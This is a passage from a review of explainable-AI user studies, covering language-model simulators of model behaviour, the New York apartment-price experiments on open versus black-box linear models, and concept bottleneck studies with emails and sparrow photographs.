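The advice about errors needs some care when there are only two classes. If the model is wrong on 80% of the test items, a predictor that learns this can score 80% by working out the right answer and giving the opposite.

Much stronger models might make better use of explanations than the simulators in the replication, which had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. But they would also be better at the tasks without explanations, and *ConSim* found little benefit from explanations with GPT-4o-mini when class names were visible.

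### From simulators to people

Several 2026 studies measured whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps another model predict its answers to related questions. The gain depends heavily on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger one did better unaided. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors and found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points for 18 models, or 11% to 37% of the room for improvement. All five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when used to predict Llama and by 18.2 points on average when used to predict other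 models, so most of what the predictor learned was evidently about the questions rather than about Llama.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Readable descriptions of that model's internal activations, produced by three tools including a sparse autoencoder, gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone, whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited content and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

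None of this establishes how well people would predict. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which language models and human participants led to similar conclusions, but says there is no proof that people would rank the concept methods in the same order. The self-explanation study that compared weaker and stronger predictors also tested 28 people on a subset of its questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw the explanations. With 700 questions in each round, a difference this small could be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A language model given the same items agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both guessed at random.

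Simulators are still useful for checking a test before anyone pays participants to take it. They can show that the class names alone are enough for a high score, or that an explanation leaks the answer. They can also narrow a long list of explanation methods to a few worth testing with people, as long as researchers treat the simulators' ranking as provisional.

They are much less suited to finding out how many concepts a person can handle. Ramaswamy and colleagues had to shorten their task for participants who were given 32 concepts, but a language model doesn't get tired or bored by a long list. The simulator in *ConSim* also doesn't have to find concepts in an image, since it reads text and receives the concepts already described. Some concept sets had 500 members, but the prompts included only those with more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class.

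## Whether predicting a model helps people use it

The experiments described so far scored people on how well they predicted a model's output. But people who use a model at work usually see its output and have to decide whether to accept it. In a series of experiments with 3,800 people, those who could predict a model best didn't make better use of it, even though knowing how a model reaches its answers might help a person recognize when those answers are likely to be wrong.

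### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments in which people estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights (an open model) or didn't (a black box). The two-input formula was:

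price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet)

The eight-input model kept these terms and added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000. The groups therefore got the same advice and differed only in what they saw of the model.

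The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the actual price for each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group worked without a model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere.

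The version of the paper published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments. All columns except the second column of figures come from the first experiment:

| Model | Error in predicting the model | Same error, prices divided by ten | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, open | $132,000 | $12,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
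| Two inputs, black box | $206,000 | $20,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, open | $261,000 | $26,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, black box | $239,000 | $22,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | – | $331,000 |

The open two-input model was the easiest to simulate, but people's predictions of its output were still off by an average of $132,000. Many people must have estimated instead of calculating, because anyone who did the sum and rounded it would have had no error.

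The open eight-input model was the hardest to simulate. Its group did significantly worse than the other three groups together in both experiments, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. It also seems to have done worse than the group given the same model as a black box, by about two standard errors in the first experiment and three in the second, judging from the published averages and test statistics. People who couldn't see the weights may have done better because they relied on what they remembered from the practice apartments. One of the eight visible weights was also confusing, since it lowered the price for each additional room.

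This is better evidence for short formulas than Rawshan and colleagues' comparison of three and six weights, because the groups were much larger, with about 250 people each in the first experiment and 150 in the second.

People with the open two-input model were better at simulating it, but their own estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people with the eight-input black box (p = 0.5). Staying closer would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's average error on these apartments was only about $180,000. In the first experiment, their reported confidence in the model was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the black-box group's, but this difference wasn't significant in the second.

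### When the model is badly wrong

The last two apartments exposed a flaw in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom no matter how small the apartment is. The researchers invented the twelfth apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model priced it at −260,000 + 1,050,000 + 726,000 = $1,516,000. The apartment had no selling price to compare with, but a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms is very unlikely to be worth that much.

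In both experiments, people with an open model were worse at spotting such a mistake than people with a black box, although the researchers had expected them to be better. They stayed significantly closer to the inflated price.

The eleventh apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. The eight-input model's price was about $90,000 lower, the exception to the rule about matching predictions. People without any model made better estimates than people with one. People with open models had larger errors than people with black boxes in both experiments, but their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's price. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the selling price and the model's price gets closer to one as it moves away from the other. The twelfth apartment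 is therefore clearer evidence of harm.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which the weights on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate, so those who had simulated the open model correctly saw $1.5 million. People with a black box tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. These lower guesses were wrong about the model but may have helped people price the apartment.

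The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed both conditions. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and they never had to guess its predictions. They then saw each apartment again with their first estimate and the model's price, and could revise. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a standard quantity called *weight of advice*:

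weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the open two-input model and the eight-input black box. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" made no significant difference either. This time, people with open models corrected the two odd apartments about as well as people with black boxes. Both explanations predict this, because participants had looked at each apartment before the weights could distract them, and the number left on the screen was their own estimate.

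A pilot for this experiment gave the clearest sign that a simple formula can be useful. In the pilot, participants made a first estimate, saw the model and its predicted price, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. Those shown the open two-input model soon began making first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned how much it added to the price for each bathroom and square foot. The researchers changed the design because this learning would have distorted the weight of advice.

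The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. Its 800 participants used only the two-input model and never guessed its predictions, so they had no simulated price to anchor on. Half of them saw a warning beside the odd apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. There were two such apartments, both with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The published version reports these average estimates:

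| Apartment | Model's price | Open, no warning | Black box, no warning | Open, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.52 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.14 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people again made worse estimates with the open model than with the black-box model, so anchoring on a simulated price can't be the whole explanation. The difference was no longer significant when people were warned, as one would expect if those with the open model had overlooked the layout.

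The evidence for overload is still indirect. The warning also asked people to consider the unusual layout, so they may have taken it as an instruction to change the price. The formula had only two weights and a constant, which is not much information to cause overload. People may instead have found the high price justified because they could see that the bathrooms added $1,050,000. The researchers didn't record where participants looked or ask them to explain their reasoning, so they couldn't tell these possibilities apart.

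### Emails and sparrows with six concepts

Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models in a similar way. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The researchers expected emails to be familiar but their concepts, such as "operational tone", to be open to interpretation. In the other study, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. The researchers expected few people to know these birds, but thought concepts such as "striped chest" would be easy to check.

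Each participant classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's label. A third also saw six boxes, one for each concept, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click a box to switch its concept on or off and see whether the label changed.

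| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| *The model alone* | 80% | 80% |

For emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. For birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but neither differed significantly from the label alone. The comparisons with the unaided bird group are also less reliable than the others. The researchers excluded 196 people from the bird study for failing attention checks, and 130 of them were in that group, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive.

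Concepts helped people most clearly on emails that the model misclassified. People who saw only the label got 55% of these right, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts. The difference is just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047) and comes from a pool of only six emails. Concepts may have helped because some of the model's concept errors were easy to notice. For example, the model detected only 7% of requests to open an attachment in the test emails, so a reader could see the request in the email and a grey box below it.

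The pattern was different for birds that the model misclassified. The published averages imply that people correctly identified about 69% of these birds with no help, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift each figure by four or five points. People who could change the concepts got 60% right. None of these differences is significant, but they suggest that wrong advice misled people about birds, as it had about apartments, and that fixed concepts did not prevent this.

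### What people did when they could change the concepts

Participants who could change concepts did so about seven times over ten emails and ten times over ten birds. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

The linear part of each model helps to explain the difference. Given the dataset's own concept labels, the linear part of the bird model classified all 59 test photographs correctly. The full model, which works from predicted concepts, was right on 81.4%, so correcting the concepts could fix every mistake. For emails, the linear part reached only about 93% with the dataset's labels, compared with 92.3% for the full model, so correcting the concepts could improve accuracy by almost nothing. The right corrections were also harder to determine for emails. When two of the researchers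 labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 90% of them for birds but only 74% for emails.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the participants who never changed a concept, accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). However, the remaining participants may have been more motivated to begin with, and the label-only group still included its less motivated members.

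The researchers reply that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding the same kind of people from the email study didn't bring a comparable improvement. Their supplementary figures weaken this reply. The exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people for birds, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails. The proportional improvement was only somewhat smaller for emails, so motivation could account for much of the gain on birds.

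Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three groups that had its help. But people who had changed at least one concept gave lower ratings than the label-only group on one of the eight questions, which asked whether the system could do better than a human novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. People who correct a model see more of its mistakes, so a lower rating could be reasonable.

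Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a right answer. In the bird study, people who saw fixed concepts tended to follow the model's correct labels less often when more of its concepts were wrong. This fits the low trust ratings for such models in the Clarity study. The trend wasn't significant by itself, but it differed significantly (p = 0.042) from the trend for people who could change the concepts, for whom wrong concepts made almost no difference.

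### Why one study found harm and the other some benefit

In both sets of results, a model's advice helped people with ordinary cases, and seeing inside the model did not significantly improve their overall accuracy any further. The results differ mainly in cases where the model was wrong. Showing people the model's formula made them worse at correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment, while showing them concepts made them better at rejecting wrong labels for emails.

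One likely reason is that the two models' mistakes had different sources. The apartment model had the right number of bathrooms and the right floor area, but its formula gave too much weight to bathrooms, so a person had to question that weight to find the error. The bird model's formula gave the right answer on every test photograph when the concept scores were right, so its mistakes came from wrong scores. A person could find those by comparing the boxes with the bird, which is easier than judging whether $350,000 is too much for a bathroom.

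The displays also gave people different things to do. The apartment study showed them weights to multiply and add. The coloured concept boxes showed them what to look for in the email or photograph and which class each concept favoured, but not the weights. If the overload explanation is right, six boxes may have been less distracting than the arithmetic. The number of inputs alone doesn't explain the different results, since even the two-input formula did harm and the concept models had six inputs.

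Being able to change the concepts may have helped people with birds, but it can't explain the benefit for emails, because that benefit appeared among people who couldn't change them. The choice of difficult cases could also matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for apartments that exposed a known flaw, while the misclassified emails and birds were ordinary test items. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same task, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

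Bogani and colleagues also didn't test simulation. They never asked anyone to predict the model's label, and the boxes didn't contain enough information to work it out. They warned participants that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different labels, because the label also depended on how strongly the model detected each concept. Unlike the apartment experiments, which show how people use a formula they can simulate, their study shows how people use named concepts.

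### Whether simulatability is the right goal

These results support an objection to making models simulatable. People who use a model's advice already have its output, so being able to predict that output adds little. They need to know when it is wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people best at predicting the model were among the worst at correcting its largest mistake. If this is typical, a builder who gives up several points of accuracy to reach five weights per class does so for a skill that most users don't need.

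The objection is persuasive for people who have to make a quick decision with a model's help, but weaker for people who have to check the model or contest one of its decisions. The defence attorney in Slack and colleagues' example can check a client's risk score only by working through the calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also give the examples of policymakers, who may want to make sure that a model used in court doesn't rely on race or a proxy for it, and field workers, who may need a decision rule they can apply themselves.

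The apartment study contains a good example of such checking. The researchers could invent the 726-square-foot apartment because they had seen from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Seeing that weight didn't help participants price one apartment, but it let the researchers predict a whole class of errors. They had time to study the model and, like auditors, were looking for faults. With a black box, they would have had to search for such cases by trial and error.

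Only some of these tasks require simulation. To check whether race is an input, a person only has to read the list of inputs. Finding a proxy for race requires information beyond the formula, because an innocent-looking input such as distance from a school could be correlated with race. Confirming that a price is correct requires the full calculation. To contest the price, a person usually has to calculate what it would have been with different inputs. For example, a buyer who thinks the third bathroom is worthless can calculate that the model would have priced the apartment at $1,166,000 with two bathrooms, and then dispute the $350,000 it added for the third.

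Contesting the output of a concept bottleneck model is harder, because a person can dispute both the concepts it detected and the weight it gave them. Suppose a filter blocks a legitimate email partly because it detected "time pressure". The sender could argue that the email contains no time pressure, or that time pressure should count for less. To show that either correction would have let the email through, they would need the model's exact scores and weights, which the coloured boxes don't provide. People might also disagree about whether the email conveys time pressure at all, as the two researchers who labelled the emails often did.

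A model's formula can be available for checking without being shown to every user. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, asking users for their own estimate before they see the model's, and warning them about unusual cases. Their fourth experiment supports the warning, and their third gives some support to asking for an estimate first. They didn't test hiding the weights, but it would let someone who wants to contest a price see the formula without distracting someone who only wants to estimate one.
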